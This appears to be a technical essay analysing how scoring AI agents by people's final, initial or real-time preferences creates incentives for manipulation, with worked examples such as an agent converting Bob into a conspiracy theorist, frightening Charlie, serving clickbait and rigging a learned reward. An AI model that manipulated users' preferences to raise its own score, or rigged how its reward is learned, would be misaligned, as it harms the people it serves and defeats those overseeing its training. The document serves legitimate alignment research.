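If a designer scores an agent only on the entropy of its actions, meaning how unpredictable they are, the best policy is to pick actions at random. Carroll and colleagues use this example to show that an agent can influence someone by accident. In Bob's case, a policy that tosses a fair coin at each step makes him a conspiracy theorist half the time from step 1 onwards. Every optimal policy influences him, so by their definition the score creates an influence incentive. But Bob's state of mind has no effect on the score, so the agent would score just as well if he were immune to conspiracy theories.

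*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for separating such side effects from changes that help the agent. The paper represents a decision as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. One node is the agent's decision $D$, another is its utility $U$ (the score), and the rest are facts about the world, such as a user's opinions. For any such fact $X$, the test is whether the agent's influence on $X$ affects the score, apart from the decision's other effects.

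The calculation uses an artificial mixture of two decisions. Keep the agent's actual decision, and let all its other effects happen as usual, but let $X$ turn out as it would have if the decision had been $d$. Write $U_{X_d}$ for the resulting score. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some such $d$ changes the expected score:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D]$$

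Here $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is what the agent can observe when it decides.

For Bob in a one-step episode, $X$ is $\theta_1$, his state of mind after the action. The best action is to influence him, which scores +100. If the agent took the same action but Bob's mind turned out as if the agent had done nothing, he would be natural Bob, who scores the action −100. Because the two scores differ, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on Bob's final preferences. Under the score for unpredictability, the same substitution doesn't change the result, so the agent has no such incentive.

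Carroll and colleagues knew of this narrower concept but chose the broader one. Much of the earlier work assumes that side effects are less harmful than changes that the training rewards, but they point to a simulated recommender in that literature for which this assumption appears to fail. Their choice seems right for predicting what will happen to users, since being converted by a coin toss is no better for Bob than being converted because the score rewarded it. The narrower concept is more informative for understanding a score. If a score rewards changing the person, a more capable agent can be expected to find better ways of doing it, whereas a score that rewards unpredictability gives the agent no incentive to persuade more effectively.

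The tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. When influenced Bob reports only −5 and +5, an agent with one step to act gets its highest score, 10, by leaving him alone, so there is no influence incentive. But if the agent still did nothing and Bob had the mind he would have had after being influenced, the score would fall to −5. There is still an instrumental control incentive because the score depends on Bob's final state of mind, even though the agent does best by leaving him as he is. The same is true of Charlie, the man whom an AI system could make anxious about dehydration.

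Derek's case shows why it helps to apply the test to each cognitive state separately. His preferences in the last state determine the score for the whole record, so the agent gains from having him ambitious again by then. If he were unhappy at the end, the same four steps of encouragement would score −40 instead of +40. His mood in the middle of the episode doesn't affect the score, because in this example the agent's latest action alone determines whether he is ambitious or unhappy next. The agent gains nothing from his unhappiness, which is a side effect of the poetry. An analyst who looked only for instrumental control incentives would find the one on his final state but miss the harm of his earlier unhappiness.

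Everitt and colleagues also show how to check for the incentive without numbers. A diagram permits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to the utility. In their example, a recommender's posts affect a user's opinions, which affect the user's clicks, and the clicks are the utility. The recommender may therefore gain by changing the user's opinions. For instance, if emotional users click more predictably, it may gain by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

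Under final-preference scoring, the last part of the chain is always present because $\theta_H$ determines how every step is scored. The diagram therefore permits the incentive whenever the agent's actions can affect the person's final state. This means only that some choice of rewards and probabilities would produce the incentive. The diagrams for Bob and Charlie are the same in this respect, although the best policies treat them very differently. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria can't compare the strength of incentives. Their definitions also cover only a single decision, but for a longer episode, one can treat the choice of a whole policy as that decision.

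A related measure, the value of control, drops the requirement that the agent can affect $X$. It is positive if the agent could score more by setting $X$ directly. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticises an earlier definition of this kind for overstating incentives, since it counts things that an agent cannot feasibly do. That criticism is fair when the aim is to predict how a present system will behave. But if no amount of exposure could persuade Bob, there would be no instrumental control incentive on his preferences, while the value of controlling them would still be positive, because a converted Bob would give +100 for an act of influence. The value of control would therefore be useful to a designer who plans to replace the agent with a more persuasive one.

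### The verdict as something the agent learns

A final-preference score also has the structure of a reward function that an agent learns while it is already acting. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents of this kind. By the end of an episode of $n$ actions, the agent has a complete history $h_n$ of what it did and observed. A learning process $\rho$ turns the history into a probability $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$ for each candidate reward function $R$, and whichever reward function the agent has learned by then rates the whole history, including everything that came before the agent learned it. A policy $\pi$ is therefore worth

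$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R(h_n)$$

The final-preference objective is the special case in which the history records the person's cognitive states and $\rho$ gives probability 1 to the reward function of $\theta_H$. The inner sum then reduces to one term, the total reward that the person's final self assigns to the history. Results about learning processes therefore apply to this objective, with "learning" here meaning observing which evaluator the person becomes.

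Armstrong and colleagues give an example of what could go wrong. A child asks a parent which career to pursue, and the answer fixes the child's reward function. The answer "banker" is worth 10 to the child, because that career is easy to do well in, and "doctor" is worth 1.

If the parents are certain to agree, the child can only find out what they think. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable. The right reward function is a fact about the environment $\mu$ that the agent is in, and the history only provides evidence about which environment that is. Formally, there must be a rule $\eta$ that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment, such that

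$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n)$$

If instead the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the answer. This process is riggable. To define that, average the reward functions that the process might produce after a history, weighted by their probabilities, and call the result $e_\rho(h_n)$. The process is unriggable if, from every point $h_m$ in the episode, the expected result

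$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, and riggable otherwise.

Bob's final-preference score is riggable because always doing nothing leads to natural Bob's reward function, while always influencing him leads to influenced Bob's. When two possible evaluators rate records differently, the score is riggable if any policy changes the odds of which one gives the verdict. Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process that lets people modify the reward function while the agent runs to be riggable. A final-preference score will therefore usually fail this test, even in cases like Charlie's, where the best policy leaves the person alone. Riggability depends on how the evaluator is chosen, so a score can be riggable even when the agent gains nothing by changing the evaluator.

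In a third, intermediate version of the story, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The expected reward function is half banker and half doctor whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But it isn't uninfluenceable, because when the parents disagree, the choice of parent still determines what the child "learns".

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse, that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history, though constructing it may require a larger set of environments. The counterpart predicts the same observations and has the same best policies.

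This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the reward functions in the construction can be strange. In the example where the parents answer independently, if both would answer "banker", the right reward function under the constructed process is one and a half times the banker's minus half of the doctor's, which neither parent would ever give as an answer.

A chess example shows what can go wrong in an unriggable process. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and normally the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to reverse the reward. Either way, the probability that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing deliberately is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward and then loses on purpose.

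The comparison with inaction also misses this trick, because it depends only on how likely each sequence of preferences is. The switch leaves those probabilities the same but changes which reward function goes with which side of the board. The instrumental control incentive does detect this, because an agent that deliberately lost the game would get nothing if its reward function turned out as though it had never made the switch. A person's final preferences could raise the same problem. Suppose users are equally likely to end up liking either of two products, with or without the assistant, but the assistant can make each user like whichever one it happened to recommend. It would then be influencing individual preferences without changing the overall figures.

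### Losing by everyone's standards

A riggable process can also lead an agent to sacrifice reward with certainty. This means choosing one policy over another even though every history that could follow from the first scores lower than every history that could follow from the second, by every reward function the process might produce. Nobody who could end up judging the agent would want it to make that choice. In a simple example from Armstrong and colleagues, the mother is sure to say "banker", the father is sure to say "doctor", and asking the mother carries an extra one-point penalty whichever career follows. The child still asks her, because that gives a reward of 9 and asking the father gives 1.

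They also trained agents in a small grid world based on the story, using Q-learning, a standard algorithm. Money lies one square north of the agent, worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope lies one square south, worth 1 to a doctor. Each move subtracts 0.1 from the score. When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent learned to walk to the mother, hear the answer and walk back to the money, which scored 9.5. Going straight north would have been better by both reward functions, and would have scored 9.9 by the banker's, but the banker's reward function counted in full only after the agent had heard the answer.

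When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them. As long as it hadn't asked, its reward function stayed an even mixture of the two careers, and it scored 4.9 by collecting the money. Under the doctor's reward function, which either parent would have told it to use, that behaviour scored −0.1. An assistant scored by final preferences could have a similar reason to end a conversation before the user has time to form an objection.

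Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. A riggable process may not do so with its actual reward functions, but there is always a way to relabel them so that the best policy does. (The relabelling has to be affine, which means that it preserves weighted averages of reward functions.)

In Bob's example, the best policy under final preferences doesn't sacrifice reward with certainty, because influenced Bob thinks constant influence is ideal. That changes if the agent's actions affect Bob in the same way but his ratings come from Carroll and colleagues' unambiguous example. Natural Bob then rates inaction 5 and influence 0, while influenced Bob rates them 25 and 20. The best policy under final preferences still influences him, even though both selves want the agent to do nothing.

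### When one self scores more generously

That example has two selves, the original self and the generous self. Inaction leads to the original self, and influence leads to the generous self. Each self gives influence 5 points less than inaction. If the agent does nothing for $H$ steps, the original self scores all $H$ steps, and the total is $5H$. If the agent does nothing until the last step and then influences the person once, the generous self scores all $H$ steps, and the total is $25(H-1) + 20 = 25H - 5$, which is higher than $5H$ at every horizon.

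Carroll and colleagues use the example to argue against the real-time objective, under which the best policy influences the person at every step except the last. The table compares the policies over ten steps.

| Policy | Original self's total | Generous self's total | Final-preference score | Real-time score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never influence | 50 | 250 | 50 | 50 |
| influence at the last step only | 45 | 245 | 245 | 45 |
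| influence at every step but the last | 5 | 205 | 5 | 185 |

Both selves rank the rows in the same order, with the top row first. The final-preference score is highest for the middle row, and the real-time score is highest for the bottom row. An agent maximizing either score therefore sacrifices reward with certainty, though the final-preference agent loses less here. It needs the generous self only at the final evaluation, so it acts once and loses 5 points by either self's measure. The real-time agent needs the generous self throughout and loses 45.

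Carroll and colleagues argue that the agent should do nothing, because both selves would prefer that and the agent should respect a judgement on which they agree. They are replying to a possible defence of the agent, that changing a person who gives 5 into one who gives 25 does them a favour by making them better off. Their reply is persuasive as long as the ratings cover everything the selves care about. They concede that the model does not separately represent what a person thinks about having one set of preferences rather than another, so such views can enter only through the ratings of actions.

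The example also suggests testing whether the best policy under final preferences changes when we add a constant to all of one evaluator's rewards, or multiply them all by the same positive number. In an ordinary MDP with a fixed number of steps, doing either to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Here, neither affects how that evaluator ranks policies. If the best policy under final preferences still changes, it must have depended on how points from one self compare with points from another.

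Subtracting 20 from each of the generous self's ratings makes them 5 and 0, the same as the original self's. A single act of influence at the end now scores $5H - 5$, which is less than $5H$, so the incentive is gone. The subtraction doesn't change what either self wants the agent to do. The agent had been exploiting only a difference in how generously the two selves give out points.

Bob's two selves disagree about what the agent should do, and the result in his case is more robust. If influenced Bob's ratings are multiplied by $k$, constant influence scores $100kH$ and constant inaction scores $10H$, so influence remains the best policy as long as $k$ is greater than 0.1. At exactly 0.1 the two policies tie, and under the strict definition there is no longer an influence incentive. If a constant is subtracted from each of influenced Bob's ratings instead, it must be more than 90 points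 to make inaction the best policy.

An analyst should report how large a shift in one evaluator's ratings it takes to change the best policy, and ask whether an error of that size is plausible. Checking only whether the best policy changes is not enough, because a large enough shift can always change it. If the agent can reliably bring about either of two endings, subtracting enough points from one evaluator's ratings will make the other ending score higher. Similarly, adding enough points to the ratings that anxious Charlie would give makes frightening him about dehydration the best policy. So under final-preference scoring, the selves' own rankings never determine by themselves whether changing the person raises the score.

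Both shifts and multiplications are worth trying because they can give different impressions of the same case. The generous self's advantage disappears after a shift of 20 points, but over ten steps it remains after multiplication by any number above about 0.204. If one self's total were positive and the other's negative, a shift could reverse their order but no positive multiplier could.

Bob's case therefore depends on whether a conspiracy theorist's points could be worth less than a tenth of an ordinary person's, and nothing in the model rules this out. Carroll and colleagues point out that comparing selves this way would require reward learning accurate enough to make their numbers comparable, and that the selves might have reasons to exaggerate. They consider the objection that if natural Bob really minded being converted, he would report a penalty large enough to prevent it. But influenced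 Bob could then raise his own numbers, and the two would outbid each other endlessly.

Natural Bob is in an even weaker position under the final-preference objective, because he can't deter the agent by giving influence a lower rating. Even if he rated an act of influence at minus a million, the agent would still influence him, since the score would use influenced Bob's ratings instead. He can prevent this only by rating being left alone above the 100 points a step that influenced Bob gives to being shown conspiracy theories.

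## Comparison with scoring by current and by initial preferences

Natural Bob's low rating for influence matters under the other two objectives. Real-time scoring uses it at every step where Bob is natural when the agent acts, and initial-preference scoring uses it for the whole episode if he starts out natural. The table compares constant influence with constant inaction when Bob starts out natural. Inaction keeps him natural, so it earns $10H$ under all three objectives.

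| Horizon | Inaction, any objective | Influence, real-time | Influence, initial | Influence, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | −200 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | −300 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

An agent with a real-time score leaves Bob alone in episodes of one or two steps and converts him in longer ones. With an initial-preference score, it leaves him alone at every horizon. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the episode begins, constant influence earns $100H$ by his initial preferences and constant inaction earns $-100H$, so the agent keeps him a conspiracy theorist. In all these cases, no mixture of the two actions beats the better constant policy.

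Carroll and colleagues give the same threshold for the real-time objective, a horizon above 2, but two of their summary tables don't match it. The table for agents that replan says influence raises the score starting at a planning depth of 2, where the totals are 0 with influence and 20 without. (It gives the right threshold for Diana, whose numbers are identical.) The other table lists Bob as a case where influence raises the score at every horizon, which is true of final-preference scores but not of real-time ones.

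### What becomes of earlier objections

In every row of the table, constant influence scores 200 points more under the final-preference objective than under the real-time one. The whole difference comes from step 0. Natural Bob rates that step at −100, and the real-time total keeps his rating. The final-preference total replaces it with influenced Bob's +100. Let $q_t(\theta)$ be the rating that cognitive state $\theta$ gives to step $t$. For any trajectory, the gap between the two scores is

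$$U_{\mathrm{FR}}(\xi) - U_{\mathrm{RT}}(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \left[ q_t(\theta_H) - q_t(\theta_t) \right]$$

Each term compares what the person finally thinks of a step with what they thought of it when the agent took it. The sum is positive when the person comes to approve of steps they objected to, and negative when they come to regret steps they liked.

A real-time agent is therefore penalized once for converting Bob and gains on every later step. Natural Bob could increase the penalty. If he rated an act of influence at $-P$, converting him at the start would earn $100(H-1) - P$, which beats $10H$ only if $P < 90H - 100$. In a ten-step episode, any rating below −800 would protect him. In a hundred-step episode, the rating would have to be below −8,900, so he would have to know how long the agent was planning for.

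The real-time and final-preference agents also respond differently to failure. Suppose again that each attempt to influence natural Bob works with probability 0.3. We saw that the final-preference agent starts trying when the episode has at least three steps, while the real-time agent needs at least six. With exactly six steps, the real-time agent tries once, at the start, and gives up if that fails. With five steps left, another attempt would earn 48 points on average, while leaving Bob alone earns 50. The agent has already lost 100 points on the failed attempt, and nothing it does later can change that. The final-preference agent keeps trying, because a single success would replace Bob's bad ratings of all the earlier attempts with good ones.

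### Real-time scores over long episodes

Under the real-time objective, converting Bob loses a fixed amount of reward, while the gain grows with every further step, so converting him is worthwhile if the episode is long enough. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result (Theorem 1) for what they call a 2-reward DR-MDP, which has finitely many external states and two cognitive states, the original one and a new one. Each action has only one possible result. The person enters the new cognitive state only if the agent takes a particular influence action in a particular external state that it can reach, and the person can never go back.

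The theorem compares long-run averages. Let $\bar r(\pi, s, \theta)$ be the average real-time reward per step that policy $\pi$ earns if it starts from external state $s$ and cognitive state $\theta$ and continues indefinitely:

$$\bar r(\pi, s, \theta) = \lim_{h \to \infty} \frac{1}{h}\, U_{\mathrm{RT}}(\xi_{0:h})$$

Write $s'$ for the external state just after the influence action, and $\Pi_0$ for the set of policies that never bring about the new cognitive state. Suppose there is a policy $\pi$ and some $\varepsilon > 0$ such that

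$$\bar r(\pi, s', \theta_{\mathrm{new}}) \;-\; \max_{\pi_0 \in \Pi_0} \bar r(\pi_0, s_0, \theta_{\mathrm{original}}) \;>\; \varepsilon$$

Suppose the changed person would be more satisfied per step in the long run than the original person could ever be. Then real-time scoring creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon, so an agent that plans far enough ahead will change the person.

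The proof constructs a policy that takes the shortest route to where it can influence the person, influences them, and then follows $\pi$. In a finite world without chance, a fixed policy eventually enters a cycle, so its long-run average exists and does not depend on the steps before the cycle. The steps taken to reach and influence the person therefore don't affect the average, however much the person originally objected to being changed. The constructed policy's average exceeds that of every policy in $\Pi_0$ by more than $\varepsilon$ per step. For every sufficiently long horizon $h$, its total is higher by more than $\varepsilon h$, so no policy that leaves the person alone can be optimal.

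The last part of the proof assumes that $\Pi_0$ is finite, which isn't quite right if policies may depend on the step number. The proof can be repaired, because any path through a finite world breaks up into cycles and a short remainder. Switching between cycles therefore can't beat the best single cycle by more than a bounded amount, and $\varepsilon h$ eventually exceeds any bound.

The theorem as stated doesn't cover Bob's case, because one step of inaction changes him back. If his conversion were permanent, the two averages would be 100 and 10 and the theorem would apply. The theorem doesn't give the episode length at which influence becomes worthwhile. If the gains from a change take years to outweigh the initial loss, that length could be longer than any system plans ahead.

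The theorem is about real-time scores, but its argument also applies to final-preference scores. Because the change is permanent, both objectives use the new self's ratings for every step after it. They differ only on the steps up to the change, which are few in the constructed policy. So whenever the theorem's condition holds and episodes are long enough, a final-preference agent also has an incentive to change the person.

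A final-preference agent can have that incentive even when the condition fails. Suppose the original self rates ordinary life at 10 a step. The new self would rate it at 50, but would give 0 to the act of influence and to everything after it. A real-time agent gains nothing from creating the new self, who would be less satisfied than the original at every step they lived through. A final-preference agent leaves the person alone until the last step and then changes them, which scores $50(H-1)$ instead of $10H$. This score is higher whenever the episode has at least two steps.

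### How the horizon affects influence

Researchers had disagreed about whether short or long horizons are safer. Some recommended keeping systems short-sighted, others had given examples of influence with a horizon of a single step, and another had reported that a longer horizon could remove some kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these findings and recommendations by pointing out that the horizon affects influence in several ways.

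A short horizon limits what the agent can do. If a change takes $N$ steps, the agent can't bring it about in a shorter episode, and can't discover it during training if no training episode lasts that long. This applies both to teaching someone a difficult idea and to slowly wearing down their resistance, so a designer who shortens the horizon to prevent manipulation may also prevent teaching.

When an agent can influence a person, the horizon determines whether doing so gains more reward than it loses. Changing someone usually means giving up reward in the meantime, which is why the real-time agent needs three steps to achieve a net gain from influencing Bob. In Bob's case, the final-preference objective removes the horizon's effect completely, because the lost reward came from natural Bob's objection, which this objective ignores once his preferences have changed.

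A longer horizon can also include later harm in the score. Suppose, for illustration, that trusting users of the news-or-clickbait recommender rate news at 2 and clickbait at 3, while disillusioned users rate them at 0 and −1. One piece of clickbait permanently disillusions a user. With one step, a real-time agent serves clickbait because it earns 3 points instead of 2. With three steps, starting with clickbait earns at most 3 points in total, while serving only news earns 6. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that this worked.

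Lengthening the episode doesn't fully solve the problem. The best real-time policy still serves clickbait on the last step, when no later rating can count against it, which brings the total to 7. An agent that keeps replanning two or more steps ahead never reaches a last step, so it always serves news.

One of Carroll and colleagues' constructed examples combines all of these effects. The agent chooses at the outset between influencing a person at every step and never influencing them, and it takes two steps of influence to change the person's preferences. The original self gives 1 to each step of inaction and −10 to each act of influence. The new self gives 9 to the third act of influence, 8 to the fourth, and one point less each time after that. With a horizon of 1, the change is impossible. With a horizon of 2 to 5, it is possible, but the 20 points lost at the start leave influence with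 a lower total than inaction. Influence has the higher total from 6 to 15 steps, but not from 16 steps on, because the new self has grown tired of being influenced.

Scoring the same example by final preferences makes influence the best policy over a wider range of horizons. The rule for the new self's ratings also applies to the first two acts of influence, which score 11 and 10 points, so the agent has no initial loss to recover. Influence scores higher than inaction at any horizon from 2 to 20 steps, ties with it at 21, and scores lower after that. By the person's initial preferences, influence never scores higher than inaction.

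A designer therefore can't choose a safe horizon without knowing which kinds of influence are possible. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender for which a longer horizon removes the incentive to use clickbait but gives the system time to discover how to make users addicted. They also construct a case where real-time influence raises the score at every odd horizon but at no even one. In that case, the long-run averages with and without influence are equal, so the condition of Theorem 1 fails.

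It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session, which depended on what the user would see next. Carroll and colleagues argue that if a company repeatedly deploys such a system, collects new data and retrains it, the system approaches the policy that is best for the whole session, at least when the predictions are accurate enough. The effective horizon is then the longest one in the measurements, even if each choice looks short-sighted.

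### Lock-in under initial preferences

Initial-preference scoring avoids most of these problems with Bob because changing his preferences doesn't change the ones used to score the agent. But it also gives the agent a reason to undo Bob's own changes of mind. Suppose Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, and a chance event later returns him to his natural state, in which he wants nothing more to do with conspiracy theories. The agent turns him back into a conspiracy theorist, because his initial preferences still determine its score. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, a term they adapt from debates about whole societies becoming stuck with one set of values. Here it means that an AI system unnaturally keeps one person in a particular state of mind.

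A real-time agent with at least three steps left would reconvert this Bob too, so the behaviour isn't unique to initial-preference scoring. Unlike the real-time agent, an initial-preference agent preserves whichever preferences the person had at the start, good or bad. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user wants in the first session and is then trained on simulated conversations to satisfy those wants. If the user starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them without it.

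Relearning the person's preferences from time to time may come too late to help, because someone the system has kept in one state of mind can ask to stay there, as influenced Bob would.

The forum essay *static vs dynamic alignment* distinguishes a statically aligned AI, which follows what a person wanted at the time of training, from a dynamically aligned one, which adjusts to what they want now. The essay argues that training will most likely produce the static kind, although the dynamic kind would be preferable. Dynamic alignment differs from real-time scoring because a real-time agent also takes into account how satisfied it could make the person by changing them. A closer match is an agent that replans at each step and scores its whole plan by the person's preferences at that moment. Carroll and colleagues show that this agent leaves natural Bob alone and keeps influencing influenced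 Bob, so it stops influencing him if chance returns him to his natural state.

This agent has no reason to change the person to get a better rating, but it may still change them by accident. In the clickbait example, it serves clickbait to users who still trust it, because those users like clickbait, and switches to news once they are disillusioned.

### Changing someone to satisfy their earlier self

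Carroll and colleagues show that an agent scored by a person's initial preferences can still gain by changing those preferences, because it may be unable to deliver what the person initially wants otherwise. This refutes the argument for initial-preference scoring, which was that an agent gains nothing by changing preferences if the changed preferences never count. In the Writer's Curse, for example, the agent pushes Derek into poetry and keeps him there because that was his ambition, and his −10 a step as an unhappy poet never enters the score.

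The Dehydration example works similarly. Left alone, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and rates that at −1, but he would rate two units at 0. The agent can't directly make him drink more, but it can frighten him into raising his target to three units, and then he drinks two, as he initially wanted. But he rates this at −5 by his new preferences.

Suppose the agent frightens him on the first of ten days, the extra drinking starts on the second, and each day's rating depends on what he drinks that day. The ten days then total −1 by his initial preferences, compared with −10 if the agent had left him alone. They total −46 by the real-time score. The initial-preference agent therefore frightens him, while the other two agents leave him alone. The final-preference agent does so because anxious Charlie would be rating it if it frightened him. Carroll and colleagues admit that the example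 is less plausible than Derek's, and they find it hard to say whether the frightened Charlie is worse off, since he now drinks what he wanted to drink.

More generally, the damage under initial-preference scoring has no limit. An example can make the changed person arbitrarily miserable without altering the agent's score, because the score includes only ratings based on the person's initial preferences.

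### When the final self is the harsher judge

The clickbait example shows final-preference scoring at its best. With the illustrative ratings from before, the scores over three steps are as follows.

| What the recommender serves | Real-time | Initial | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| news, news, news | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| news, news, clickbait | 7 | 7 | −1 |
| clickbait, clickbait, clickbait | 1 | 9 | −3 |

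The initial-preference agent serves only clickbait, because it is always scored by the preferences users had before they were let down, when they still liked clickbait. The real-time agent serves clickbait only at the last step. The final-preference agent serves news throughout, because disillusioned users would give a lower score to everything it had served, including the news they were happy with when they read it. A single piece of clickbait would therefore lose the agent far more than the point it gains.

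This good result depends on the user's disillusionment lasting until the verdict. If one serving of news were enough to restore the user's trust, the final-preference agent would serve clickbait twice and finish with news. The user, trusting again by the time of the verdict, would rate the record at $3 + 3 + 2 = 8$, although scoring each step by the user's preferences at the time would give $3 - 1 + 0 = 2$. The real-time agent would still serve news twice and clickbait once.

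Charlie's protection has the same weakness. If the agent could calm him down just before he gave his verdict, he would rate his days of drinking two units by his original preferences, at 0. Frightening him would then raise the final-preference score, however miserable he had been in between.

### A gradual change of taste

In the examples so far, people's preferences have changed in a single step. In the Overcooked kitchen they change gradually, because each onion a person delivers moves their liking for onions, $\theta$, halfway from its current value to 1. A person who began by liking only plates ($\theta = 0$) has $\theta = 1 - 2^{-n}$ after delivering $n$ onions, so each onion changes their taste less than the one before.

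Carroll and colleagues describe the robot's incentives in words. Calculating how much the person enjoys their own deliveries shows how the objectives differ in strength. The table leaves out the 25 points per dish, which the players earn regardless of who does which job.

| What the person delivers | Initial | Real-time | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 plate (one dish) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 onions (one dish) | 0 | 1.25 | 2.625 |
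| 10 plates (ten dishes) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 onions (ten dishes) | 0 | 28 | 30 |

The last two entries in the bottom row are rounded. For one dish, the real-time robot gains only a quarter of a point by blocking the plates, because the person doesn't enjoy the first onion at all and is only half keen on the second. The final-preference robot gained 1.625 because the person's later enthusiasm counts for those onions as well. Over ten dishes, the two robots' gains are nearly equal. The person's early reluctance loses the real-time robot at most 2 points in total, however long they play, while the gain grows by about 2 points with every dish. Bob's case had the same structure, with a fixed loss of 200 points.

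The initial-preference robot has an incentive to keep this person on plates, and Carroll and colleagues describe how far it might go. The person wanders into a far corner of the kitchen, finds nothing to do there and passes an onion on the way back. Putting the onion in a pot would take almost no effort and help the score, but it would also move $\theta$ to 1/2, and the person might then choose to work with onions from now on. The robot would therefore benefit from blocking them from picking it up. It wouldn't give up many points to do this, though. A dish is worth 25 points, so losing one would make sense only if it saved more than 25 of the person's plate deliveries.

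A small change in the person's initial preferences can reverse which task the initial-preference robot steers them towards. Suppose they begin at $\theta = 0.3$, so that they like delivering a plate more than twice as much as delivering an onion. Each dish takes three onions, so by their initial preferences onion duty is worth 0.9 per dish and plate duty 0.7. The robot now steers them towards onions, as it would anyone who starts with $\theta$ above 1/4, and after one dish their $\theta$ has risen to about 0.91. This change in preferences is a side effect, since the robot's score would be the same if they never grew to like onions.

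When preferences change gradually, it is harder to say when the robot has gone too far. Kanwal and Tran propose comparing how a person's preferences change with how they would have changed under a baseline policy, and limiting both the total difference over the horizon and how quickly it builds up. In the kitchen example, the first onion changes the person's taste the most, so a limit on speed alone might prevent that change but allow a long series of smaller ones that add up to the same taste.

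### Is the final-preference objective the most open to influence?

Carroll and colleagues work out the best policy for each example under each objective and mark whether the behaviour seems acceptable. They stress that these marks are their own judgements and that readers may disagree.

| Example | Real-time | Initial | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | influence (undesirable) | leave alone if he starts natural (desirable); influence if he starts influenced (undesirable) | influence (undesirable) |
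| Writer's Curse | leave alone (desirable) | encourage throughout (undesirable) | encourage until the last step (undesirable) |
| Clickbait | news, then clickbait on the last step (desirable) | clickbait (undesirable) | news (desirable) |
| Diana's trainer | nudge (hard to assess) | leave alone if she starts tired (roughly desirable); nudge if she starts energised (hard to assess) | nudge (hard to assess) |
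| Dehydration | leave alone (roughly desirable) | raise his target to three (hard to assess) | leave alone (roughly desirable) |

The real-time entries for Bob and Diana hold from three steps on. The mark for real-time clickbait is generous, since that policy ends by disillusioning the user. The mark may reflect the paper's definition of how preferences evolve, which leaves out the effect of the last action.

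They also claim that final-preference scoring is the objective most susceptible to influence incentives, because it ignores what the person's earlier selves thought. The case counts don't support this. If natural Bob and tired Diana are the starting points, the final-preference and initial-preference agents each change the person in three of the five examples, as does the real-time agent if clickbait on the last step counts. The final and initial objectives each get two undesirable marks, and the real-time objective gets one. In the case described earlier of a person whose changed self rates everything higher, the real-time agent influences them at almost every step and the final-preference agent only once.

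But counting these examples tells us little, because Carroll and colleagues built them to show that each objective can fail. The better evidence for their claim is how much a change in the person's preferences affects the agent's score under each objective. Under the initial-preference objective, the change has no effect in itself. Under the real-time objective, it affects the ratings of the remaining steps, and under the final-preference objective, it affects the ratings of every step, including those already taken. The final-preference agent is therefore the most sensitive of the three to such changes, and has the strongest reason both to turn Bob into an admirer and to avoid turning a reader into a critic.

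The claim is therefore false as a ranking that holds in every case, since Clickbait is a counterexample, but it looks largely right as a prediction about capable systems. If a final-preference agent can reliably bring about any of several final selves, it chooses the one who will rate it highest. It can avoid any number of selves who would rate it poorly, as long as it can produce one who would rate it highly enough. Clickbait and Dehydration include only two or three possible selves, none of whom would give such a high rating, but a system that talks with someone every day for a year has many more to choose from.

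## Recognising final-preference scoring in the training of AI systems

Developers rarely decide explicitly which version of a person should score a system. Instead, the way they collect training feedback determines it. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues match each common training method to the objective it most resembles. They present the matches as informal, because much depends on what counts as a step and on whether people rate their own conversations or someone else's.

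Whether training resembles final-preference scoring depends on who gives the feedback, when they give it, which steps it covers, and whether the agent could have changed that person by then. The two are similar when a person waits until after the last step to judge all the steps, and the agent's actions could have affected how they judge.

Suppose Bob talks with a chatbot and gives the whole conversation one thumbs-up or thumbs-down at the end. This is close to final-preference scoring, because his preferences at the end determine the score for everything, including the messages from before he changed. If he rates each message as it arrives, Carroll and colleagues match the training to the real-time objective. Strictly, though, he rates a message after reading it, so the evaluator for step $t$ is $\theta_{t+1}$ rather than $\theta_t$, and changing his preferences involves no initial loss.

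The final-preference formula adds up separate ratings for the steps of a conversation, and a single rating for the whole conversation may not equal that sum. For example, Bob might judge mostly by the last few minutes. His final state would still determine his rating, so the agent could still gain by changing that state, but the best policy might differ from the best one under the formula.

| Feedback | Who gives it, and when | What it covers | Closest objective |
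|---|---|---|---|
| clicks on recommendations | the user, at each step | the latest recommendation | real-time |
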